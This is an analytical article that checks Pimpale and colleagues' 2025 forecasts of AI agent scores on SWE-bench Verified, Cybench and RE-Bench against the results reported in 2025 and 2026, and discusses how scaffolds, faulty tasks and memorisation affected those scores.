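# How Govind Pimpale's agent capability forecasts compared with actual 2025 results

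## What the paper predicted and how it made the predictions

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted how well AI agents would score on three benchmarks over the following two years. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The paper was posted on 21 February 2025 and revised on 3 March. Its main forecasts are for January 2026, so they can now be compared with actual scores.

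Joint first authors Govind Pimpale and Axel Højmark did the work in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Their supervisors were Jérémy Scheurer and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Pimpale and Højmark ran all the experiments and analyses, and Pimpale wrote the text with Hobbhahn. Scheurer came up with the project, and Højmark thought of using Elo, the chatbot rating that all the published forecasts depend on.

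Earlier work had mostly predicted how an average model would perform. Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict frontier performance, the best that exists at a given date, because the best systems determine what AI can automate and are the most likely to bring new risks.

### What a score means on each benchmark

SWE-bench Verified measures software repair using 500 real problem reports ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The agent gets the text of an issue and the project's code, and it has to edit the code to fix the problem. The edited code must then pass two sets of tests that the agent never sees: those that failed before the original human fix, and those that already passed. The score is the share of issues for which the code passes both sets, so 54% means 270 issues out of 500.

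"Verified" means that software developers checked the benchmark's tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, and OpenAI removed 68.3% of them, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests could reject a correct solution. The developers estimated that only 45 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified would take more than an hour to fix.

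*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) measures hacking skill with 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a secret string, the flag. In one task, the agent has to get past a login page that uses one-time passwords. To do so, it must find a username and password leaked in the source files and exploit a type-checking bug to skip the one-time password. A task counts 1 if the agent produces the flag and 0 if it doesn't, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest task and 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024. Without step-by-step guidance, none solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

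RE-Bench measures machine-learning research engineering and comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* describes it as a suite of seven environments. A score of 1 matches the baseline that human experts set, and an agent can score higher. Pimpale and colleagues took 1.67 as the ceiling, the average of the highest scores that the benchmark's creators thought achievable on each task. This ceiling is an estimate, and AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* puts the maximum at around 2.0.

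### Six routes from a date to a score

Pimpale and colleagues started from a model's release date and the amount of computation used in its initial training, both of which can be known or estimated without testing the model. They adjusted the computation figure because developers often train small models for longer than is efficient so that the models are cheap to run. Each quantity can be used to predict a benchmark score in three ways, which makes six methods in all.

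The direct method fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the score straight from date or computation. This shape suits percentage scores because they start near zero, climb, and flatten as they approach the maximum.

The other four routes use what this field calls a two-step method. The first step predicts a general measure of capability from the date or the computation, and the second predicts the benchmark score from that measure. The authors tried two such measures:

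- **PC-1** is the first principal component of a table of models and their scores on many benchmarks. It is the single number that captures the most variation between models. In earlier research by Ruan and colleagues, it accounted for about 80% of that variation.
- **Elo** is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a website where users see two anonymous answers to the same question and pick the better one. The site computes ratings from these choices, much as chess federations do from games.

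For the first step the authors fitted a straight line, Elo = c·date + d, and they fitted it on frontier models only. A model is on the frontier if no earlier model had a higher rating. For the second step they fitted the S-curve

score = σ(e·Elo + f), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)),

and here they used every model they had, strong or weak. Their reasoning was that a given level of general capability should translate into the same benchmark score whether or not the model was the best of its day. That is one attraction of the two-step method, since frontier models are rare by definition and the second step doesn't have to rely on them alone. The authors also found it plausible that some underlying general ability drives most scores.

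### The backtest

To choose between the six routes, the authors checked how well each would have predicted scores that were already known. They used 38 models from a public leaderboard, with results on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then fitted each route on the oldest group to predict the second, on the two oldest to predict the third, and so on. They report the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is roughly the typical size of a miss, so an RMSE of 0.10 means a typical miss of about 10 percentage points.

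| Route | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The route from release date through PC-1 came first, and the one through Elo came second. The forecasts nevertheless used release date and Elo, for practical reasons. Developers of the leading models had mostly stopped publishing how much computation they use, which left release date as the only workable starting point. PC-1 requires a full set of benchmark results for every model, which many leading models lacked, whereas almost all of them had a Chatbot Arena rating. Elo also has no upper limit, while PC-1 stops being informative once models approach full marks on the benchmarks behind it.

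Accepting an RMSE 0.013 higher in exchange for much better data seems reasonable, especially as the errors come from so few frontier models that the ranking of the top two methods could easily be luck. The backtest's short test windows are more worrying. Some were only two months long, while the forecasts reached a year or more ahead, and Pimpale and his coauthors say they have little evidence about longer periods. It is also more worrying that none of the six benchmarks involved agents. The backtest could show that Elo tracks how well a model answers questions, but the forecasts also relied on the untested assumption that Elo tracks how well a model fixes software over fifty steps.

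An Elo rating only has meaning relative to the other models on the site at the time. Pimpale and coauthors therefore ask readers to treat each forecast as conditional, an estimate of how well a model would score if it had a certain rating relative to the models of early 2025.

### Simple agents and the best agents

The same model can score very differently depending on its scaffold, the software that turns it into an agent by supplying tools, prompts and limits. OpenAI reports that on an easier version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a given model by improving its scaffold, prompts and tools or by using extra computation. Pimpale and colleagues accounted for elicitation by making two forecasts.

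The low-elicitation forecast is for models in a simple, untuned scaffold. Pimpale and co-authors built one with a command-line shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and capped each run at 50 messages and 2 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). When the text grew too long for a model to process, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages other than the instructions. They did not run repeated attempts and pick the best. Their prompt for SWE-bench Verified included a short list of steps, such as finding the faulty file and writing a new test, but they added no such guidance for Cybench. They ran 17 models this way on the two benchmarks. For RE-Bench, they used scores that METR had shared for eight models.

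The high-elicitation forecast is for the best publicly reported agents, whatever their scaffold. It combines the paper's own results with those from public leaderboards. The scaffold can make a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in late 2024, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold, and the best public agent built on it solved 62.2%. The data points are less alike than those in the low-elicitation forecast, because SWE-bench's own leaderboard includes everything from bare loops to systems that make several attempts at a task and review them. RE-Bench had no public results of this sort, so it got only a low-elicitation forecast.

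### One forecast, step by step

The authors printed their data, which makes it possible to rebuild the low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified. What follows is a reconstruction from that data and not a calculation that appears in the paper. Seven of the models were on the Elo frontier:

| Model | Release date used | Elo | SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 March 2022 | 1106 | 5.0% |
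| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 1256 | 17.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | 20 June 2024 | 1268 | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 1274 | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o (August version) | 6 August 2024 | 1285 | 20.6% |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 1306 | 18.2% |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 1335 | 34.2% |

A least-squares line through these seven points rises by about 77 Elo points a year and reaches 1401 at the start of January 2026. For the second step, 14 of the 17 models have both a rating and a SWE-bench Verified score. The best-fitting S-curve through them is roughly

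score = σ(0.0130 × (Elo − 1388)),

so a model with a rating of 1388 would solve half the issues. Putting in 1401 gives σ(0.17), or 54%, which is the published forecast. The same two formulas also give the date for a score of 90%. That score needs a rating of about 1557, another 156 points, which at 77 points a year takes until January 2028. The paper has the same month.

The reconstructed forecast also depends heavily on a few data points. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was released well before the other six models, the line rises by only 67 Elo points a year and the forecast falls to 49%. Near the middle of the curve, a difference of ten Elo points changes the predicted score by about three percentage points. The second step, which converts Elo to a score, fits the data less closely than the first. GPT-4o mini had a slightly higher rating than the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but solved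 less than a third as many issues, evidently because users of the chat website were rewarding something other than skill at repairing code.

### The forecasts

| Benchmark | Elicitation | Score in January 2026 | Threshold | Expected date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Low | 54% | 90% | January 2028 | – |
| SWE-bench Verified | High | 87% | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
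| Cybench | Low | 55% | 90% | June 2027 | – |
| Cybench | High | 66% | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | Low | 0.73 | 1.0 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The SWE-bench Verified figures are 54% and 87% in the paper's abstract and results section, but 55% and 85% in its introduction. The first pair is the one to use because it also appears in the web summary that Apollo Research (2025) published under the paper's title. The 90% thresholds are arbitrary markers of strong performance, whereas the RE-Bench threshold of 1.0 is the experts' baseline.

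For comparison, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores from around the end of 2024 as 55% on SWE-bench Verified (71.7% after OpenAI announced its o3 model), 35% on Cybench and 0.60 on RE-Bench. The Cybench forecasts were the boldest extrapolation. No model in the authors' own runs had solved more than 20% of the tasks, but they expected a model with the same simple scaffold to solve 55% about a year later. They expected tuned agents to beat simple ones by only 11 points on Cybench, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified. They explained that far fewer people had tried to build good agents for Cybench.

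Pimpale and his co-authors calculated the intervals in the table by bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 random resamples of their data and repeated the forecast on each one. These intervals show how much the forecast moves when the data points change, but not whether a straight line from date to Elo is the right shape or whether the trend will hold. Even so, the interval for RE-Bench covers almost eight years, which suggests that eight models were too few. All the distributions have a longer tail on the late side, so the forecasts leave more room for long delays than for very early arrivals.

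### What the authors warned about

Pimpale and colleagues listed the small number of frontier models among their limitations and wrote that it should make readers quite uncertain about the results. They also described the low-elicitation forecasts as conservative because they had put little effort into their scaffold. METR had told them much the same about its RE-Bench runs, so the 0.73 might be too low as well.

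The main warning from Pimpale and his coauthors concerned inference-time computation, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. In September 2024 OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first of a series of models that learn to reason at length before they answer and that improve with more time to think. Nearly all the data behind the forecasts came from older models, whose progress had come mainly from larger initial training runs. Only two of the 17 models that the team ran itself, o1-mini and o1, were of the new type. If the new approach sped up progress, a trend line fitted to the older models would be too shallow, and the team said even the high-elicitation forecasts could then be too conservative. According to Apollo Research's summary, some team members already thought their estimates were too low.

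## SWE-bench Verified: too high for the best agents, too low for simple ones

The forecasts for January 2026 were 87% for the best agents, which was about six points too high, and 54% for models in a simple scaffold, which was more than twenty points too low. They implied a gap of 33 points between the two groups, but the actual gap was about four.

### The best agents

The table shows the main increases in the best scores that developers reported in launch announcements or system cards (technical reports released with new models). In a single attempt, the agent submits one solution per issue. Many single-attempt figures are averages over several complete runs, which makes them more precise but doesn't raise them. With parallel attempts, the agent writes several solutions to the same issue, and a selection step picks the most promising one to submit.

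| Date | Model | Single attempt | Parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.3% |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | – |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | – |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | – |
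| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | – |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | – |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports the scores for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). The last two rows come from its system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 covers only 477 of the 500 issues. Counting the other 23 as failures would lower the score to 71.5%.

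At the end of 2025, the best single-attempt score was 80.9%, about 30 issues short of the forecast. The high-elicitation forecast was for the best public agents of any kind, including those that make several attempts, so 82.0% is arguably the fairer comparison. Either way, the forecast was five or six points too high, a smaller miss than the typical 9.5 points in the paper's backtest.

The forecast for reaching 90% was more accurate. Its central date was March 2026, and Mythos Preview passed 90% on 7 April. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to that model. Fable 5, Anthropic's first generally available model above 90%, scored 95% in June. Both dates are well inside the forecast's 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027.

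This was partly luck. The forecast curve rises smoothly, passing 87% in January and 90% in March, while the actual record stayed at about 81% for more than four months and then rose 13 points with a single model. No generally available model reached 87% until mid-April, when Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to the AI directory There's An AI For That.

### The simple agents

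The closest match to the paper's simple scaffold is mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines from the team behind SWE-bench. The model writes one shell command, the program runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits its changes. The SWE-bench team uses it for a "bash-only" leaderboard, where every model gets the same prompt and only a command line. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, also uses mini-SWE-agent, and Epoch AI has its own simple loop.

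| Scaffold | Tools | Limits per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues | Command line, Python shell, file editor | 50 messages, 2 million tokens |
| mini-SWE-agent on the bash-only leaderboard | Command line | 250 steps, $3 |
| Epoch AI, since February 2026 | Command line, two file-editing tools | 2 million new tokens, 20 million repeated ones |

Epoch counts repeated tokens separately because a model receives the whole conversation again each time it acts. Most of its input in a long run is therefore repeated text.

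Simple agents passed the forecast score of 54% about half a year early. In July 2025, SWE-bench announced that mini-SWE-agent had reached 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. By January 2026 the leaderboard's best score was about 74%, for Claude Opus 4.5. The software developer Simon Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports that the same model scored 76.8% in a new round of tests the next month. Changes to the agent may explain part of the rise. Version 1 had to extract commands from the model's text, whereas version 2 uses the models' built-in format for calling tools, and SWE-bench warns that the two versions' results are not necessarily comparable. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives 76.4% for both Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which were both released in November 2025. The forecast was therefore between 20 and 23 points too low.

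The forecast for when simple agents would reach 90% was further off. The paper predicted January 2028, but Vals AI measured 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released about 19 months earlier, in June 2026. By 1 September 2026, ten models had passed 90% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 5 led with 97.0%, and the cheapest of the ten, GLM 5.3 Flash, solved 92% at about two cents per issue.

Some of the difference could come from the looser limits. An agent that may take 250 steps has time to recover from mistakes that would use up 50 messages. SWE-bench (2025) plotted how many issues each model had solved after a given number of steps. Claude Sonnet 4 kept solving more issues until about 100 steps, so it would have solved fewer under the paper's cap. GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, and the team advised against running it for more than 50. Vals AI measured 69.0% for GPT-5, so it would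 very probably have scored above 54% with a 50-step cap as early as August 2025. If the paper's 50 messages include tool replies, the cap is only about 25 steps. The token limit looks less important, since Opus 4.5 averaged about one million tokens per issue in Vals AI's runs, half of what the paper allowed.

### Why the scaffold came to matter less

In the paper's data, the choice of scaffold was worth 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33% against 62.2%). For later models, the developers' own scores can be set beside runs in mini-SWE-agent:

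| Model | Developer's score | SWE-bench, February 2026 | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | – | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 75.6% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | – | 88.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | – | 95.0% |

The gap was zero to seven points for models from late 2025 and early 2026, and it had disappeared for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

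The main reason is probably that models learned to do what scaffolds used to do for them. Pimpale and colleagues noted that the best scaffolds of 2024 had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. A model that already does these things on its own gains little from such prompts. When Anthropic prompted Opus 4.6 to use its tools more than 100 times and to write its own tests first, its score rose from 80.8% to 81.4%.

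Results for the same model in different scaffolds fit this explanation. In Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a listing of published results, Opus 4.5 scores between 77.8% and 79% in three scaffolds, including mini-SWE-agent. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores between 68.4% and 76% in the same three.

Vals AI found that commercial coding agents did worse than mini-SWE-agent's bare loop. Opus 4.8 scored 85.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in Codex and 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent. The commercial agents also stopped much sooner, so the scores don't isolate the effect of scaffold quality. Opus 4.8 ran for a little over two minutes per issue in Claude Code and more than nine in mini-SWE-agent.

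The gap also narrowed for a reason unrelated to changes in the models. Developers' headline scores increasingly came from simple scaffolds, so the "best public agent" and the "simple agent" became nearly the same. Anthropic's 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5, for example, came from an agent with only a command line and a file editor.

The other reason is that people built better simple scaffolds. Epoch AI overhauled its scaffold, test environments and token limits on 12 February 2026, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. The paper's scaffold also seems to have been weak for its type. Anthropic had reported 49% for the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet with just a command line and a file editor, so the difference between two simple scaffolds accounts for 16 of the 29 points.

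In 2025, a scaffold that didn't suit the task could still lower a model's score substantially. The HAL team at Princeton ran the same models in SWE-agent, which is built for this kind of task, and in a general-purpose agent designed for many benchmarks. On the team's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 72% of the issues in SWE-agent and 40% in the general-purpose agent. The test used only 50 issues and ran each once, but a 32-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. It seems that strong models no longer needed an elaborate scaffold but still needed one suited to the task.

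### Did mixing the data distort the high forecast?

Pimpale and colleagues fitted the high-elicitation curve to simple-scaffold and leaderboard scores together, which could easily make it too steep. Few people build sophisticated agents around weak models, so the weak models' scores come mostly from the simple scaffold, while the strong models also have scores from tuned agents. Some of the gain from tuning then appears in the curve as an effect of the strong models' higher Elo.

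The published forecasts suggest that the curve was steeper. The reconstructed low-elicitation forecast had a coefficient on Elo of 0.013. If Elo rises by the same 77 points a year, the coefficient must be roughly 0.02 for the score to rise from 87% at the start of January to 90% in March.

Mixing the data probably steepened the curve, but it is harder to say whether this caused the overshoot, because a forecast without the mixing would not necessarily have been better. One alternative was to use the low-elicitation curve and assume that tuning multiplies the odds of solving an issue by a fixed factor. Tuning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds from 0.49 (33% solved) to 1.65 (62.2% solved), a factor of about 3.3. Applying that factor to the low forecast of 54% gives 80%, almost exactly the actual result. But the match would have been a coincidence, because simple agents did much better than 54%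 and tuning multiplied the odds by much less than 3.3. Another alternative was to draw a curve with the shallower slope through the best agent's own 62.2%, which gives 88%, slightly worse than the published forecast.

### Did faulty tasks hold scores near 80%?

When the record stalled at about 81% in the winter of 2025–26, it was natural to suspect that many of the remaining issues couldn't be solved. If so, the forecast of 87% would have been impossible to reach from the start, and the error would have been due to the benchmark.

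The best evidence for this is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI took the 138 issues (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each issue, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). If those 82 were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

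Most of the faults involve tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited issues, the tests require a detail that the description doesn't mention. For example, one issue is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description doesn't include. One issue in a mathematics library, for instance, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a fix for three.

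Epoch AI doubted that such faults explained the plateau. It put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%, which would allow scores of at least 90%. It had also found that the models it had run had together solved 87% of the issues. Scores well above 81% were therefore possible, and 87% was not an upper limit, because that figure can only rise as more models are tested.

Later results showed that an issue can be faulty and still be solvable. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, failing about 30 issues, so it must have solved at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15, so it must have solved at least 67. Both models also failed fewer than 50 issues, which is Epoch's upper estimate (10%) of the number that are faulty. OpenAI described its 82 issues as extremely difficult or impossible, and its engineers were checking whether the tests could reject a correct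 solution, not whether they would reject every solution.

The plateau also seems to reflect more than broken tests. In Vals AI's runs, Opus 4.5 solved 88% of the issues that would take a developer less than 15 minutes, 75% of those that would take up to an hour, and 40% of those that would take one to four hours. A lack of skill would produce this pattern, although longer fixes also involve more details that the tests require but the issue doesn't state. Fable 5 solved between 93% and 96% in all three groups.

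When a test demands something an agent was never told, the agent can sometimes guess it from the conventions of the surrounding code. It can also have memorized the answer, since the issues and their fixes are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 issues that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled this from the release notes of a later version of the software.

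To see how common such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per issue. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact details for some issues. Given only an issue's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the task and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and it stopped reporting them. These results show that the leak was real and widespread, but not how much it raised scores.

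Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorisation on Mythos Preview's scores. It had a Claude model compare each solution with the original human fix and estimate the probability that the solution came from memory. It then removed every issue on which any tested model's solution looked memorised and recalculated the scores. At a deliberately strict setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the issues in each of three SWE-bench benchmarks. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6, which was 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement, but acknowledged that the model had probably memorised some of the harder issues.

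This is decent evidence that most of the jump was real, but the method only checks whether solutions resemble the original. A model that remembers only that the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` could write the rest of the code itself, and its solution might look nothing like the original.

Anthropic also pointed to similar gains on other benchmarks, including a rise from 53.4% to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. That evidence is now weaker, because OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too, even though the best models score 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that incomplete fixes pass.

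Leaked solutions would have inflated both of the January 2026 results, so removing their effect would make the forecast for the best agents look worse and the one for simple agents look better. However, leaks are unlikely to explain the whole gap for simple agents. Opus 4.5 solved about 114 more issues in mini-SWE-agent than the forecast implied, whereas Anthropic's strict filter flagged at most 75 issues as possibly memorised by any of the models it checked.

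## Cybench and RE-Bench: progress was faster than forecast

On these two benchmarks, every forecast for January 2026 was too low. The best Cybench score at the end of 2025 was 82%, compared with forecasts of 55% for simple agents and 66% for the best agents. On RE-Bench, the forecast was 0.73, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 or 1.13, depending on who calculated the average. The Cybench forecasts would still be too low if the model had failed every task that the testers left out. The RE-Bench comparison is less certain, because Google left out two of the seven tasks and gave the model many attempts at the others.

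### Cybench at the end of 2025

The 82% comes from Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey that AI Digest ran. The survey counted only unguided runs, in which the agent gets no step-by-step help. The figure matches the score in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. Anthropic gave the model a code editor and a terminal on a Linux system with standard hacking tools. This setup is much closer to the paper's simple scaffold than to the elaborate ones of 2024, so it seems fair to compare the result with both forecasts. The forecasts were 16 points too low for the best agents and 27 points too low for simple agents.

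The 82% is a pass@1 score, the average share of tasks that the model solves in a single attempt. Anthropic usually runs each task 30 times, which also gives a pass@30 score, the share of tasks solved at least once in 30 attempts. Pass@30 can be far higher. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30. Pimpale and colleagues didn't let their agents retry tasks and keep the best result, so pass@1 is the right score to compare with their forecasts.

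None of Anthropic's scores in the table below covers all 40 tasks. The company left out one task in November 2025 and three in February 2026, citing infrastructure problems and lack of time, and five in April 2026, citing only infrastructure problems. The last column shows each score with the omitted tasks counted as failures.

| System card | Model | Tasks run | pass@1 | Omitted tasks counted as failed |
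|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 60% | 59% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | 82% | 80% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 79% | 73% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 93% | 86% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 89% | 78% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 100% | 88% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | 100% | 88% |

The April figures come from *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity chapter of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic ran each task 30 times for the older models and 10 times for Mythos Preview, according to a companion page on the same site.

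Opus 4.5 has three different scores, and leaving out tasks doesn't fully explain why. In February it solved 79% of 37 tasks, or about 29. In April it solved 89% of 35, or about 31. Removing tasks can't increase the number a model solves, so Anthropic must have swapped some tasks or changed the way it ran them. The same applies to Opus 4.6, whose score rose from 93% to 100%. The 93% is the better figure for what Opus 4.6 could do at its release, since it comes from Anthropic's card for that model, which also reports a pass@30 score of 100%.

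These differences don't rescue the forecasts. Even the lowest figure for Opus 4.5, 73%, is seven points above the forecast for the best agents.

### When agents passed 90% on Cybench

As late as October 2025, the Cybench forecasts looked accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, had scored 60%, which was between the two scores that the paper predicted for January. Opus 4.5 came out eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5 and scored 22 points higher, and Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after that and scored another 11 points higher.

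Opus 4.6 was the first of these models to score above 90%, on 5 February 2026. The paper's central date for the best agents was ten months later, in December 2026, and its 95% interval began in April 2026. This is the only one of the paper's three published intervals that did not contain the actual date.

The omitted tasks matter more here than they did for the January score. If Opus 4.6 had failed all three, it would have scored 86%, below the threshold. To reach 90% on the full 40 tasks, it needed an average success rate of about 53% on those three. It very probably would have managed that, since it solved 93% of the others and Anthropic didn't omit the three for being too hard. If Opus 4.6 would have fallen short, the next candidate is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and which needed to solve only one of its five omitted tasks. That date would be just inside the interval,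 but still eight months ahead of the central forecast.

Anthropic concluded in February that Cybench was saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell strong models apart. In the April results, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on it. But when the models had to turn crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded at least partly in 84% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 15%, according to *Section 3*.

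Cybench's tasks come from public competitions, so models may have seen some of the solutions in training. But hacking scores also rose quickly on other tests. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that the company developed with an outside partner, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if any of 10 to 200 attempts worked, so these results are closer to pass@30 than to pass@1. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish, so skill at competition tasks evidently didn't yet carry over to longer operations.

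### The starting scores on Cybench were low

The highest Cybench score in the paper's own runs was 20% (eight of 40 tasks), by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other testers had already measured higher scores for 2024 models. AI Digest told its survey respondents that the same Claude model had scored 35%, and learned only later that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

The paper's data include no Cybench score for o1, which had the highest Elo of the 17 models, so the curve had no point at the top of the Elo range, where it mattered most. The two low-elicitation forecasts (55% in January 2026 and 90% in June 2027) imply a curve on which a model with o1's rating would solve only about 27% of the tasks.

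Some of the difference may come from the number of attempts. Cybersecurity evaluators often give a model several attempts, and the 35% and 45% scores may each reflect more than one. The paper's scaffold, which had no special prompt for Cybench, probably mattered too.

A rough calculation shows how much the low start could have cost. The two low-elicitation forecasts imply that the odds of solving a task (the share solved divided by the share unsolved) grow about fourfold a year. Applying that growth to each of the starting scores gives these results:

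| Starting score | Implied score in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 20%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the paper's scaffold | 57% |
| 35%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as cited by AI Digest | 74% |
| 45%, o1 in the US government test | 78% |

The first result is close to the published forecast of 55%, so the calculation seems to approximate the paper's method reasonably well. The other two are four to eight points below the actual 82%, so the low starting point could explain most of the 27-point miss for simple agents. If the 35% and 45% came from repeated attempts, faster progress explains more of the miss and the low starting point less.

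### What a RE-Bench score depends on

In each RE-Bench task, an agent gets working machine-learning code and tries to improve its performance. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, and the overall score is the average across tasks. One task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. The starting version takes 300 seconds and the expert's takes 94. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro got the time down to 47 seconds, which scores well above 1.

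A score of 1 is harder to reach than the phrase "expert baseline" suggests, because it doesn't represent what a typical expert achieves in a day. METR had skilled machine-learning engineers attempt the tasks, and AI Digest lists their scores for different amounts of time:

| Time per attempt | Median expert | 90th-percentile expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 8 hours | 0.66 | 1.22 |

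The forecast of 0.73 was therefore already slightly above the median expert's result after a full working day.

Repeated attempts also raise scores. The best of eight human attempts, each eight hours long, scores 1.27, almost double the median for one attempt. AI agents benefit too, and testers often run many attempts because each one is cheap. The best agent score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR gave it 128 half-hour attempts at each task and kept the best result, for about $1,300 in total. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 0.60 with 16 two-hour attempts, for about $600.

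Keeping the best run is largely fair because in most of the tasks the agent can see its score while it works, so it could pick out its best result without help from the testers.

### Gemini 3 Pro's result

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, using METR's simple "modular" scaffold with very few changes. It left out two of RE-Bench's seven tasks because they require internet access. In one, the agent fine-tunes GPT-2 to answer questions, and in the other it builds a scaffold for programming contests in Rust.

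For the other five tasks, Google DeepMind allowed 32 hours each, split into 16 two-hour attempts. It made 24 runs per task, repeatedly drew random samples of 16 from them and took the highest score in each sample. This gives a steadier estimate of the best-of-16 score than a single set of 16 runs would. For the Scaling Law Experiment task, Google DeepMind used the average of the runs instead, because the agent can't see its score and so couldn't choose its best attempt.

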